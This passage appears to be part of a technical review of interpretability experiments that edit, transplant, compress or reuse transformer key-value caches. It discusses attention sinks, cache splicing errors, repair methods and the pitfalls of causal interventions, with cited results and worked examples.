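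In between, the extreme values dominate the length of the vector. Dividing by that length shrinks the other values almost to zero, so the attention step receives nearly the same input for every sink token and computes nearly the same key in every prompt. In heads with a sink, ordinary queries lie closer to this key than to the other keys.

The direction of a sink key seems to matter more than its length. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that in models that process audio and video, sink keys and values were shorter than those of other tokens. Zeroing the largest dimension of the sink keys greatly reduced the attention they received, and removing the dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on two benchmarks.

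The masking formula explains why editing a sink has large effects. If a sink has weight 0.9 and a value near zero, masking it multiplies every other weight by 10, and the head's output becomes ten times as large. Masking the third token in the earlier example changes the other weights by less than 1%. Systems that keep only the most recent part of the cache have this problem. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out, and keeping four of them brings it back to normal. Those tokens have almost no meaning, so someone who deletes the start of a prompt and sees the model fail can't conclude that the model needed the information there.

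Sun and colleagues found that periods and line breaks can also become sinks. In the order example, the line break after the status might be one. If so, zeroing its entry could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the order. A transplant from the "shipped" prompt would be safer, because sink keys are nearly the same in both prompts.

Edits during prefill can stop a sink from forming. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tests that replaced the early-layer states of future sinks with those of an average token. This often suppressed the sinks, and replacements at later layers within that early range worked better.

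Changing other tokens' keys along the sink's direction can also shift attention. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) shows that in vision-language models, shrinking the part of each key that points along the sink key changes how the remaining tokens share attention. Some methods edit the sink on purpose. *BOS Summary* (2026) distinguishes methods that change how much attention the sink gets from those that change what it carries, for example by writing information about the context into it.

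How much sinks matter depends on the architecture. When Sun and colleagues trained models in which each head could scale down its own output according to the current token, sinks almost disappeared and perplexity barely changed.

### Replacing keys with their nearest neighbors

In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested how closely a replacement key must match the original. They blanked out the answer to a question in each of a set of passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They then gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the blanked passage and the question, and had it generate eight tokens. An output counted as correct if it contained the answer.

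Over 200 questions, the model scored 0.180 with the blanked passage (the floor) and 0.665 with the full passage (the ceiling). The floor is above zero because the rest of the text sometimes gives the answer away.

The researchers also collected 6,000 keys that the same model had computed on other passages. For each key they wanted to replace, they found its nearest neighbors in this collection and moved the key toward one of them:

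k_new = (1 − α) · k + α · k_neighbor

| Neighbor used | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.180 | 0.185 | 0.110 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4th nearest | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.120 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 16th nearest | 0.180 | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

Complete replacement with the nearest key scored 0.000, even though the replacement keys had a cosine similarity of 0.826 to the originals and their logits had a correlation of 0.892 with the original logits. The small rises at α = 0.1 are within sampling error.

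No cell in the table could have shown the fact moving from one cache to another, although Deng and colleagues present the results as evidence that substituted keys can't transfer a fact. The unedited cache comes from the blanked passage, so every row starts from a baseline without the answer. The neighbors come from unrelated passages, which weren't chosen to contain the answer either.

The scores instead show that the replacement keys disrupted the model. Keys that only failed to carry the fact would have left the score at the floor of 0.180. The score fell to zero, so the model also lost the ability to use the text it still had. In general, a score below the floor means that an edit has damaged the model, and it is weak evidence of what information the edited entries contain.

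The same collapse occurred in every model whose score was high enough to drop noticeably. The researchers repeated the complete replacement on seven models with 6 to 36 layers, and none scored above 0.008. Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, fell from a floor of 0.350 to 0.000. The smallest model scored only 0.025 even with the full passage, so its result adds little evidence.

The method replaced each key separately with a real neighboring key, so the edited cache could combine keys from many different passages. Almost certainly, no text could have produced the cache as a whole.

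### Why similar keys can give different attention

Two sets of logits can be highly correlated and still produce different attention weights. If the logits for four tokens change from 5, 4, −3 and −6 to 4, 5, −3 and −6, the correlation between the two sets is 0.99. But the first token's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27, and the second token now has the largest weight.

Cosine similarity has the same weakness. A cosine of 0.995 corresponds to an angle of 5.7 degrees. If a key would have a logit of 30 when aligned with the query, turning it by that angle from its actual direction can change its logit by up to 3, which can multiply its weight relative to the other tokens by up to 20.

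In *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) compared two edits with almost the same cosine similarity. One added random noise to the cache of the blanked passage, and the other replaced that cache with the one the model computed from the full passage.

| Edit | Cosine to the original cache | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.9999 | 0.180 |
| Noise | 0.999 | 0.120 |
| Noise | 0.995 | 0.005 |
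| Cache from the full passage | 0.9949 | 0.445 |

Noise at 0.995 nearly eliminated correct answers, while a genuine cache slightly further from the original raised the score well above the floor. The result with the genuine cache also shows that a substituted cache from the same model can carry a fact. The rule in the other paper's title, to augment a cache and not replace it, is therefore too broad. It fits caches that researchers construct or assemble from parts, but not ordinary transplants.

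Another test started from the full passage and disturbed only the first layers. Adding noise to the first layer's keys, at a cosine of 0.822, cut the score from 0.665 to 0.030 with the other 27 layers untouched, so the damage doesn't require errors to build up across many edited layers. Replacing keys with their nearest genuine keys, at the same average similarity, did no harm in one layer (0.695) or three (0.745), and accuracy declined only when about eight or more layers were edited. The model can evidently use neighboring keys in part of the cache but not throughout it.

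Values tolerated more damage than keys, as the formulas at the start of this section suggest. Destroying 13 of 256 value coordinates did not hurt the model's performance, but the same damage to keys ruined it.

Deng and colleagues tested whether the model greatly amplifies unnatural changes to keys. They measured the readout gain, which is the size of the change in what the model reads from the cache divided by the size of the change in the key. The gain averaged 0.506 for changes that led away from natural keys and 0.343 for changes that stayed among them. Both averages are below one, the first is only about 1.5 times the second, and no layer showed a sudden jump.

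This rules out simple amplification. The researchers conclude that small changes to keys alter which tokens get the most weight in the softmax. That fits the results, and an average gain could easily miss changes in a few close cases that decide the answer. But the evidence is indirect, and counting how often the edits changed which token had the most weight would test the explanation directly.

### Replacing the residual stream instead

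Deng and colleagues had more success when they replaced residual streams. They ran the model on the full passage, then copied the residual stream at the answer's positions, at a single layer, into a run on the blanked passage. The model then computed the layers above it as usual. On 120 questions with a floor of 0.200 and a ceiling of 0.742, this method scored 0.533 at layer 4, 0.550 at layer 8 and 0.567 at layer 12.

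The paper's summary compares a score of 0.742 for replacing the residual stream with 0.000 for substituted keys, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The 0.742 covers only questions that the model answered correctly from the full passage, so the ceiling is 1 by definition, and the substituted keys came from unrelated passages. A fairer comparison is with the genuine cache that scored 0.445. By the recovery measure, replacing the residual stream closed 68% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and the genuine cache closed 55%.

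Adding noise gives better evidence that residual streams tolerate more noise than the cache does. Accuracy stayed nearly level when the researchers disturbed the copied streams down to a cosine of 0.90, while noise in the cache ruined accuracy at 0.995. They describe this as about 20 times more room, because 0.90 is 0.10 below a cosine of 1 and 0.995 is only 0.005 below. Measured as angles, the disturbances are about 26 and 6 degrees, so the streams have about 4.5 times more room.

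They attribute the difference to the softmax, which acts on keys directly but on a residual stream only after further processing. The keys and values in the layers above also match the edited stream, which probably helps.

A transplant can also add the donor's cache to the recipient's instead of replacing it. When the recipient could attend to both, it scored 0.555 without any training, compared with the floor of 0.180.

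### Steering and scaling without collapse

Other researchers make large edits to the cache and still get fluent, useful output. One example is cache steering, described earlier, which uses the formulas

K* = K + c_k · S_k  and  V* = V + c_v · S_v

Here S_k and S_v are the average differences from the training prompts, and c_k and c_v are the multipliers. Belitsky and colleagues found that the method also works on a large model, raising Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6% on a set of competition math problems and from 40.4% to 45.0% on graduate-level science questions. Outputs also became longer, as one would expect if the edit encourages reasoning. For example, Llama-3.2-3B's average answer grew from 160 to 285 tokens.

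Steering slightly lowered accuracy on grade-school math for Llama-3.2-3B (from 68.5% to 67.2%) and Llama-3.1-8B (from 76.3% to 75.8%). Its effect also depends on its strength. On Llama-3.2-1B, science accuracy peaked at 55.0% but fell below 52% when the value multiplier exceeded 8, which is worse than the 53.7% without steering. This decline was still gradual, unlike the collapse that noise caused, probably because the key edit is so weak.

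Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, edit values alone. Their method, V-Steer, addresses conflicts between a system message and a user, for example when the system message asks for English and the user asks for French. The model should follow the system message but often doesn't. V-Steer rescales the cached values:

v → (1 + γ₊) · v for the system's instruction
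v → (1 − γ₋) · v for the user's conflicting instruction

The default settings are γ₊ = 2.5 and γ₋ = 0.75, so the method multiplies the first group by 3.5 and the second by 0.25. It does this only in heads where the user's instruction contributes more to the predicted token than the system's does.

Suppose a head gives the system's instruction a weight of 0.3, the user's 0.6 and everything else 0.1. After the edit, the head behaves as if the weights were 1.05, 0.15 and 0.1. They no longer add up to one, but the rest of the prompt contributes as much as before. Multiplying the attention weights themselves by the same factors, 3.5 for the system's instruction and 0.25 for the user's, would give 0.81, 0.12 and 0.08 after the softmax rescales them, so the rest of the prompt would contribute less.

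V-Steer raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's instruction from 6.8% to 83.5% in one test. It raised Llama-3.1-70B's rate from 4.9% to 92.0% in another. Scaling the attention weights achieved rates of 58% to 79% across the tests. With V-Steer, 0.02% of outputs became repetitive, compared with 0.29% when Zeng and colleagues edited every head.

When the researchers scaled the whole system and user messages rather than only the conflicting instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. With γ₋ reduced to 0.25, the model scored 64.2% and still followed the system's instruction 60.6% of the time. At extreme settings, it appeared to resist attempts to hijack it, but only because its output had become incoherent. An experimenter who scores only one behavior could mistake this damage for success.

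So a big enough change to the values can still disrupt the layers above, even though the attention output itself changes in proportion.

### Large deletions that do little harm

Deleting most of a model's cache can do little harm if the entries are chosen well. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, estimate how much removing each entry would change the model's next-token probabilities, and delete the entries that matter least. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, Qwen3-8B scored 48.9 with its full cache, 47.9 with half of it removed and 47.4 with three quarters removed. With 90% removed, the score fell to 41.6. An older method that ranks entries by the attention they receive scored 40.7 with three quarters removed, which is lower than the new method's score with 90% removed.

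Removing cache entries lowers scores more on tasks that depend on finding specific details. On RULER, a retrieval benchmark, removing three quarters of the cache lowered the same model's score on 16,000-token texts from 79.5 to 68.8.

Adjusting the remaining entries helps further. Wagner and colleagues keep the original keys but give each remaining entry a new value and a multiplier on its attention. They choose these to keep the head's output and the total attention to the passage close to the original on a sample of queries. Without the multipliers, attention would shift to the question from a passage that had lost most of its entries. The best methods of this kind shrink the cache to a fifth or a tenth of its size with almost no loss of accuracy.

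Noise that barely changes the direction of the keys can do more harm than deleting three quarters of the entries. Deng and colleagues infer that a model tolerates large changes in directions that its queries don't distinguish, but only very small ones in directions that they do. Cosine similarity treats all directions alike, so to predict whether an edit will disturb attention, a researcher has to compare the attention weights and outputs before and after the edit, using the queries that the model will produce.

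## What errors arise when a cache is reused in another context?

Suppose the shop in the order example processes its cancellation policy once, re-rotates the cached keys, and inserts the entries after a customer's messages. The positions are right, but the policy's tokens never attended to those messages. Their first-layer entries are still correct, but from the second layer upward, the entries were computed as if no conversation came before the policy. A spliced entry therefore lacks information it would normally contain, whereas a stale entry holds outdated information. The model still processes everything after the splice as usual, so the customer's next question can attend to both the messages and the policy.

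### The cost of the missing context

In *RelaxKV*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss without any position error. They divided long texts into 512-token chunks and cached each chunk separately, but gave its tokens the positions they would have in the complete prompt. They then joined the cached chunks and tested the models on seven LongBench tasks.

Qwen3-14B's average score fell from 52.8 with ordinary prefill to 30.8 with the joined chunks. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 55.7 to 27.4, but the loss varied by task. Llama's score on trivia questions dropped only from 88.0 to 83.7, while its score on an English passage-retrieval task dropped from 69.0 to 11.0. Finding the right passage requires comparing many chunks, whereas a trivia question usually needs one fact, which a single chunk can supply and the model may already know.

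Several kinds of error can contribute to such losses, and each needs a different remedy.

### Every passage starts like a new text

When a model processes a passage alone, the passage's first token usually becomes an attention sink because nothing comes before it. A cache joined from several passages cached separately then has several sinks. Chen and colleagues averaged Llama-3.1-8B's attention over all layers and found a sharp spike at the start of every cached document.

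Extra sinks take attention away from the other tokens. If a head gives its only sink a weight of 0.9, all the other tokens share 0.1. With four sinks that each have the same logit as the original, the other tokens share 1/(1 + 4 × 9), or about 0.03.

To prevent this, Chen and colleagues placed eight trained vectors before each document and eight after it, using the same vectors for every document. They also tried ordinary tokens in the same places. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

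| Added around each document | Biographies | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Finding a planted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Repeated start-of-text marker | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Repeated line break | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Trained vectors | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

Because the vectors are identical for every document, they can't carry information from one document to another. Much of the loss must therefore come from something other than missing links between documents, and the extra sinks are a plausible cause. But the vectors are also partly specific to the task they were trained on. Those trained on biographies scored 0.18 on HotpotQA, worse than adding no vectors. The method recovered 91.5% of the full-recomputation score with four documents in 8,000 tokens, but only 76.5% with sixteen documents in 32,000 tokens.

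A simpler remedy is to process each document after the instructions that will open the final prompt, then keep only the document's cache entries. *SAFE-KV* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on 100 prompts with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first token of the answer matched ordinary prefill in 61% of cases when the documents were cached with nothing before them, and in 90% when they were cached after the instructions. The documents had their correct positions in both conditions.

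### A missing chat template

Pustovit found that caching text without the special markers that a chat template puts around messages lowers accuracy. The paper's summary gives the loss as 6 to 7 percentage points, but the overall losses were 6.0 points on Qwen3-8B and 5.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. On questions that required linking two paragraphs, Qwen lost 6.4 points and Llama lost 7.4. On questions that compared two things, Qwen lost 4.8 points and Llama lost none.

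Adding too many markers also lowers scores. Applying Llama's template separately to the system message and the user's message inserts a second start-of-text marker, which lowered the score by another 1.5 points. Pustovit suspects that such formatting differences explain why some earlier studies found that cached knowledge worked better than the same text in the prompt.

These losses come from comparing two different texts, unlike the errors of a splice. Pustovit therefore recommends checking that the cached and new tokens together exactly match the complete prompt. Zhang's code tokenizes the complete prompt once and then divides the result, because tokenizing each document separately can change the tokens at its edges.

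### The boundary and the links between facts

When a cached passage is spliced into a new context, its first few tokens have not attended to the text just before it, as they normally would. Li calls the resulting error a seam, and measured it by comparing the next-token logits from a spliced user profile with those from full recomputation. On Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing one token at the boundary raised the cosine similarity between the two sets of logits from 0.94 to 0.994.

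One token can't restore everything that the rest of the profile missed, so most of the measured error must have come from the boundary. The first token of an isolated passage is also probably its attention sink, and the repair may work partly by removing that extra sink, though Li didn't test this.

Recomputing the boundary doesn't help when a fact deep inside one passage depends on a fact in another. Li tested this with a memory in which one line named the setting that governs a request and another line gave that setting's value. When both lines were in the same cached block, Llama-3.1-8B's decision agreed with full recomputation in 76% of 80 cases. When the block boundary fell between them, agreement dropped to 46%. Only one of the two arrangements agreed with full recomputation in 26 cases, and it was the single block in 25 of them.

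According to Li, the model computed the second line without access to the first, so no entry recorded the connection. The model could still attend to both lines when it answered, but it then had to find the setting, look up its value and choose an action all at once. Splitting two independent facts in the same way reduced agreement by only 4 points, although Li ran that comparison on Mistral-7B. Even when the linked facts stayed together, agreement was 76%, so reuse still changed about a quarter of the decisions.

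### Recomputing a small share of the tokens

Recomputing the whole cache would remove all of these errors, but reuse would then save no computation. Two earlier systems, CacheBlend and EPIC, recompute only selected tokens. *InfoFlow KV* (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how each system selects them. CacheBlend compares cached and full-context states in the first few layers and recomputes the tokens whose states differ most. EPIC recomputes tokens at fixed places, such as the start of each passage.

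Neither system considers the question. Teng and colleagues recompute the tokens that receive the most attention from the question, and they measure that attention with every token at its position in the final prompt. Qi and colleagues also rank tokens by the question's attention, but choose a separate set in each layer. To save more computation, they let the recomputed tokens attend only to other selected tokens.

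| Average over seven LongBench tasks | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prefill | 52.8 | 55.7 |
| Joined chunks, no repair | 30.8 | 27.4 |
| CacheBlend | 45.9 | 40.0 |
| EPIC | 47.0 | 46.1 |
| RelaxKV | 53.1 | 57.6 |

CacheBlend and EPIC recomputed 20% of the tokens in this comparison, while RelaxKV selected 15% in each layer. RelaxKV's actual workload is more than 15%, because a token selected in a high layer has to pass through all the layers below it.

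Teng and colleagues report similar gains from recomputing 15% of the tokens. With Qwen3-14B and separately cached passages, the HotpotQA score was 0.592 with ordinary prefill, 0.306 without repair and 0.595 with their method. The repair was less complete on MuSiQue, whose questions also require linking several facts. The corresponding scores were 0.372, 0.101 and 0.339. Position errors may have contributed to the unrepaired scores, because Teng and colleagues cached each passage with positions starting from zero.

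RelaxKV scored slightly higher than ordinary prefill on both models, so a higher score doesn't always mean a closer match to prefill. Teng and colleagues found a clearer example on NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.186 with ordinary prefill and 0.281 with separately cached passages and no repair. The errors from separate caching changed the model's behavior in a way that happened to raise its score.

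The repaired caches also still mix old and new entries. In RelaxKV, a token's entries above the highest layer that selected it keep their old values, so its lower and upper layers reflect different contexts. A model can score well with such a cache even though no text could produce it.

### Why repairing the evidence isn't enough

Zhang used a stricter measure, the share of questions on which the reused cache led to the same short answer as ordinary prefill, whether or not that answer was correct. Zhang cached each document after the prompt's instructions and at its final position, so the remaining error came from caching it without the earlier documents. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on 47.2% of 500 HotpotQA questions and 37.8% of 500 questions from 2Wiki, a similar benchmark.

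Recomputing only the document that contains the evidence doesn't fix the cache entries for later documents, which the model computed without that evidence. Zhang therefore recommends choosing a starting document and recomputing that document and everything after it. The table compares several repairs on 250 synthetic questions with many distracting documents.

| Part of the context repaired | Same answer as ordinary prefill |
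|---|---|
| None | 41.6% |
| Documents with the evidence | 54.4% |
| Four random documents | 58.0% |
| Linked intervals | 80.0% |
| Evidence and everything after it | 93.6% |
| All documents | 99.6% |

A linked interval is a stretch of documents that a human reader would see as a plausible chain of reasoning. Repairing it left a fifth of the answers different, so some of the entries that matter lie outside the documents a person would pick out. The amount of recomputed text doesn't explain the advantage of suffix repair. In a separate test on 100 2Wiki questions, repairing four consecutive documents covered 73% of the context and preserved 79% of the answers. Suffix repair, which covers everything from the same starting document onward, covered 79% of the context and preserved 97% of the answers.

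Zhang also moved a single evidence document through a prompt with 19 documents, using 50 questions for each position. When the evidence came first, repairing only that document left the rate of matching answers at 42%, while repairing everything from it onward raised the rate to 100%. Repairing only the first document could not have helped, because it had no missing context before it, so its entries were already correct and all the damage was in later documents.

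Results for the other positions complicate Zhang's explanation. When the evidence was early in the prompt but not first, repairing only the document containing it raised the rate from 48% to 94%. Most later documents still lacked the evidence, just as they did when it came first, so that lack can't fully explain the failure at 42%. A repaired document may stand out because it is the only one whose entries reflect other documents, but Zhang's tests don't settle this.

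Faithful repair also took a lot of computation. Zhang's most accurate method preserved 100% of answers on HotpotQA and 98.4% on 2Wiki, but recomputed 95% and 93% of the context, respectively. The prompts in these tests put the evidence first and gave it the highest retrieval scores, which helped the method choose a starting point. When Zhang shuffled the documents and removed the scores, the method preserved about 91% of the answers. No setting that preserved answers well was faster than ordinary prefill.

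The result of the repair also depended on how Zhang obtained the replacement entries. In most of the tests above, Zhang copied them from an ordinary prefill, but a working system has to compute them from the faulty cache that precedes them. On prompts with 67 documents, copying preserved 64% of answers and computing preserved 44%, although both methods repaired the same documents. The copied entries contained information from earlier documents that the faulty cache lacked. Copying entries from a correct run therefore also brings in information from outside the region those entries cover.

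### When a splice works well

Li reports much better results for splicing whole policies. One example is a policy that allows a refund only if the order's status is "delivered", followed by twenty general guidelines. Li cached it alone, moved it to its new position, and asked about a pending order. The model answered "escalate", as it did after full recomputation.

Across twelve models, the next-token logits after such splices had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.999 with those from full recomputation. In 24 tests over eight subject areas, models that could do the task made only correct decisions. The cosine similarity alone would be weak evidence, because it covers the whole vocabulary and almost none of those tokens are plausible answers.

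Agreement between decisions can also be misleading, because a model that always gives the same answer will show full agreement whatever the cache contains. Li notes that smaller models often did this when deciding from a user's stored profile without reasoning first. Llama-3.1-70B's decisions did vary, and 93% of them matched those from full recomputation after a splice with one repaired boundary token.

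Several differences probably explain why Li's results are much better than Zhang's. Li's policies mostly contain everything needed to apply them, and the model combines the rule with the customer's order in text processed after the splice. Zhang's questions often require links between documents that the model never processed together. The number of documents also matters. In Zhang's tests with a single piece of evidence, reuse without repair preserved every answer with up to four documents and at least 99% with eight, but only 80% with sixteen.

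Some differences show up in longer outputs but not in a single decision. Li ran an agent with a spliced memory over twelve-turn sessions. Its next-token logits had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with those from full recomputation, but its chain of thought matched the original in only 31% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

Part of that mismatch would occur even without the splice, because rounding alone can change a long continuation, as described earlier. A different chain therefore doesn't prove that the splice did serious damage. The difference still matters to a researcher who analyzes the reasoning itself, because the two runs contain different text and each later token attends to the text of its own run.

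### Reconciling splicing with failed key substitution

The edit behind these successes had little in common with the one in the previous section, where Deng and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by replacing cached keys with similar ones. The results therefore need not conflict, though they seem to. In a third experiment, Deng and colleagues replaced the cache of a passage whose answer they had blanked out with the cache of the full passage, an edit that falls between the other two.

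| | Li's splice | Full-passage cache | Key substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part replaced | A whole passage | A whole passage | Each key separately |
| Source | The same passage, cached alone | The same passage with the answer restored | Keys from unrelated passages |
| Keys and values | Moved together | Moved together | Keys only |
| Result | Logit cosine of 0.90 to 0.999 | Score of 0.445, against 0.180 unedited | Score of 0.000, against 0.180 unedited |

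In a splice, every key comes from the right token and stays paired with that token's value. The first layer is exact. All the tokens in the passage lack the same earlier text, so their errors are likely to be related, which would leave the order of their attention logits largely intact. In the key substitution, neighboring keys could come from different passages, so their errors were not related in this way. A query could then give the most weight to the wrong token and receive that token's value.

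As noted earlier, the key substitution shows damage to the model rather than a failure to transfer a fact, so the cache of a complete passage could still work in another context.

The three experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. A researcher could separate the differences by replacing only the keys, or only the values, of a spliced passage with those from ordinary prefill. If either replacement did more harm than leaving the splice alone, then keeping keys and values together would itself matter. Inserting a complete passage of unrelated text, with its keys and values intact, would test how much the source matters.

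### What accuracy hides from an experimenter

Accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. In one of Zhang's tests on 2Wiki, the repair started from the earlier of two randomly chosen documents. Accuracy fell from 45.2% to 43.4%, but 83 of the 500 answers differed from those of ordinary prefill. Of the changed answers, 66 were wrong and 17 were right. Many of the wrong answers replaced other wrong answers, and the newly correct answers offset some of the newly wrong ones.

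Suppose a researcher deletes a passage from this reused cache and finds that 10% of the answers differ from ordinary prefill. That is weak evidence about the passage's effect, because reuse alone changed 17% of the answers. The error can also vary with the quantity being studied. Zhang found that, without repair, 42% of answers stayed the same when the evidence came first and 84% when it came last. A researcher who used joined caches to study whether models neglect early evidence could mistake this difference for a property of the model.

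Reusing a cache can change how a model computes an answer even when the answer stays the same. If the order's status comes before the cancellation policy in an ordinary prompt, the policy's entries may already encode that the order can be canceled. Spliced policy entries can't, because they were computed without that status, so the model has to combine the status and the rule later. Both runs may cancel the order, but overwriting the status entries could change the decision in the spliced run and not in the ordinary one.

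## When does an edit mislead about what later tokens read, and which controls help?

A researcher who edits a cache usually watches the model's answer. In the order example, the model may still cancel the order after the edit, deny the request as predicted, or do something unrelated, such as ask for the customer's address. Any of these results can lead the researcher to a wrong conclusion about what later tokens read, even if the code works correctly.

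### "No effect, so the model doesn't read it"

Misleading null results most often occur because later entries still hold the old information, as described earlier. They can also occur because of how the model combines several entries. Suppose the status line and the line break after it both hold the order's status, and the model reads both. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes only one of them.

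| How the model uses the two entries | "Pending" run, one entry changed to "shipped" | "Shipped" run, one entry changed to "pending" |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels if either one holds "pending" | Still cancels | Now cancels |
| Cancels only if both hold "pending" | Now denies | Still denies |

In both rows, one of the two edits has no effect, although the model reads both entries. A researcher who ran only that edit could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the entry. Transplanting in both directions catches this mistake here, but not in every case. If three entries hold the status and the model follows the majority, changing one has no effect in either direction, so the researcher has to change several at once.

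Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, found a similar pattern in versions of GPT-2 trained to reason without writing. Before answering, these models take six "latent" steps, in which they produce internal vectors instead of words. Each step adds entries to the cache. In a typical problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13. The donor is a similar problem in which 11 red balls remain, so its answer is 19. The researchers transplanted the donor's entries and recorded how often 19 became the most likely of a few candidate answers, usually four. The table gives the results for three models they trained with the same method.

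| Entries transplanted | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent steps only | 37.0% | 20.8% | 42.7% |
| Prompt only | 20.3% | 42.7% | 14.1% |
| Both | 87.0% | 86.5% | 90.6% |

In the third model, adding the prompt's entries to the transplanted latent entries raised the success rate from 43% to 91%. Transplanting only the prompt's entries did worse than guessing among four answers, so someone who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use them.

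The model can also compensate for an edit. It may recompute the answer from text still in the cache, such as the recipient's own question in the filler-token experiment. Later layers may also counteract the change and push the output back toward the original answer, which researchers call self-repair.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) gives a similar explanation for a result in a reward model, a network that scores responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. The last layer's multilayer perceptron seemed to contribute 5.60 points to a good response's lead over a worse one. But replacing its output with the output from the worse response had almost no effect, while the same edit to the first layer's perceptron changed the score by 30.31. Nadaf argues that parallel paths compensate for the late edit.

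Compensation can't explain the result for the last perceptron, because only a rescaling and a linear readout come after it. A simpler explanation is that the edit may have missed the token that determines the score. The library copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter response, while the model computes the score from the final token. If the worse response was shorter, the edit never reached the better response's final token, and changes to the last perceptron's activations at other tokens can't affect the score.

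To rule out such problems, a researcher needs a positive control, an edit that uses the same code and should change the answer, and does. One option is to edit the status and then recompute the suffix. If the decision changes, the status matters to it, and the size of the change shows how much of the effect the smaller edit missed. Suffix recomputation can't show where the missing effect is stored, because it changes all the later entries.

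Ding and colleagues also report a much better supported null result. In a model with 8 billion parameters, transplanting the latent entries on arithmetic problems never produced the donor's answer, while transplanting the prompt's entries always did. Zeroing the latent entries left the original answer ranked first in all 24 problems tested, but zeroing the prompt's entries reduced that share to 42%. The right answer already ranked first before the model took any latent steps. So the model didn't need the latent entries for these problems, although they may still hold a copy of the answer that it would use if the prompt's entries were missing.

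### "The predicted effect, so this is the natural route"

Suppose the model denies the request after the edit, as the researcher predicted. The edited entries may have acted through the same parts of the network as a real "shipped" status would, or through parts that no real prompt activates.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied when this difference matters. They show that mixing parts of two natural states can create an unnatural one. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r centered at the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its center. With enough swaps, mixing creates unnatural states for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.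 They also found that three common kinds of edit in trained models all produced states further from the natural ones than two samples of natural states were from each other.

Such a divergence is harmless to many claims if the next computation ignores it. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v for which W·v = 0. Then

W(h + v) = W·h + W·v = W·h

and the layer's output doesn't change. Similarly, adding a vector to a cached key has no effect on attention if the vector is perpendicular to every query that the model compares with that key. But the individual products inside the multiplication do change, so the edit could still mislead someone who was studying those.

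A divergence can be harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural states in a given context but becomes active under an edit. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network. Its input is four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and each of its three units computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
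u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the average A state minus the average B state:

(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

| State | Input | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
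| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce class A, as predicted. But the first edited state gets its whole score from u₃, which is zero for every natural state. An experimenter who looked only at the output would think the vector had reproduced how the network normally recognizes A. The second edited state reaches class A through u₁, which the first natural A state also uses, so the hidden pathway through u₃ explains only the first result.

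Grant and colleagues test their explanation by moving the edited states to the nearest point between the two natural A states. The hidden unit then becomes inactive and the score drops to zero, which they take as confirmation. However, both edited states land on the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as A. The correction therefore replaces one unnatural state with another, so the drop to zero is weak evidence about the original edit.

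They don't conclude that divergent edits are worthless, because the harm depends on the claim. If the claim is only that adding this vector can make the network output A, the experiment proves it. Likewise, if the model denies a request after entries are transplanted into its cache, the experiment proves that those entries can cause a denial, even if no text could produce the edited cache. But it can't show how much the entries contribute in ordinary use. For example, u₃ supplies the entire score in the first edited state but none of it in natural states.

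An edit can also cause a dormant change, which has no visible effect in some contexts but alters the output in others. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number c that stands for the context:

y_A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
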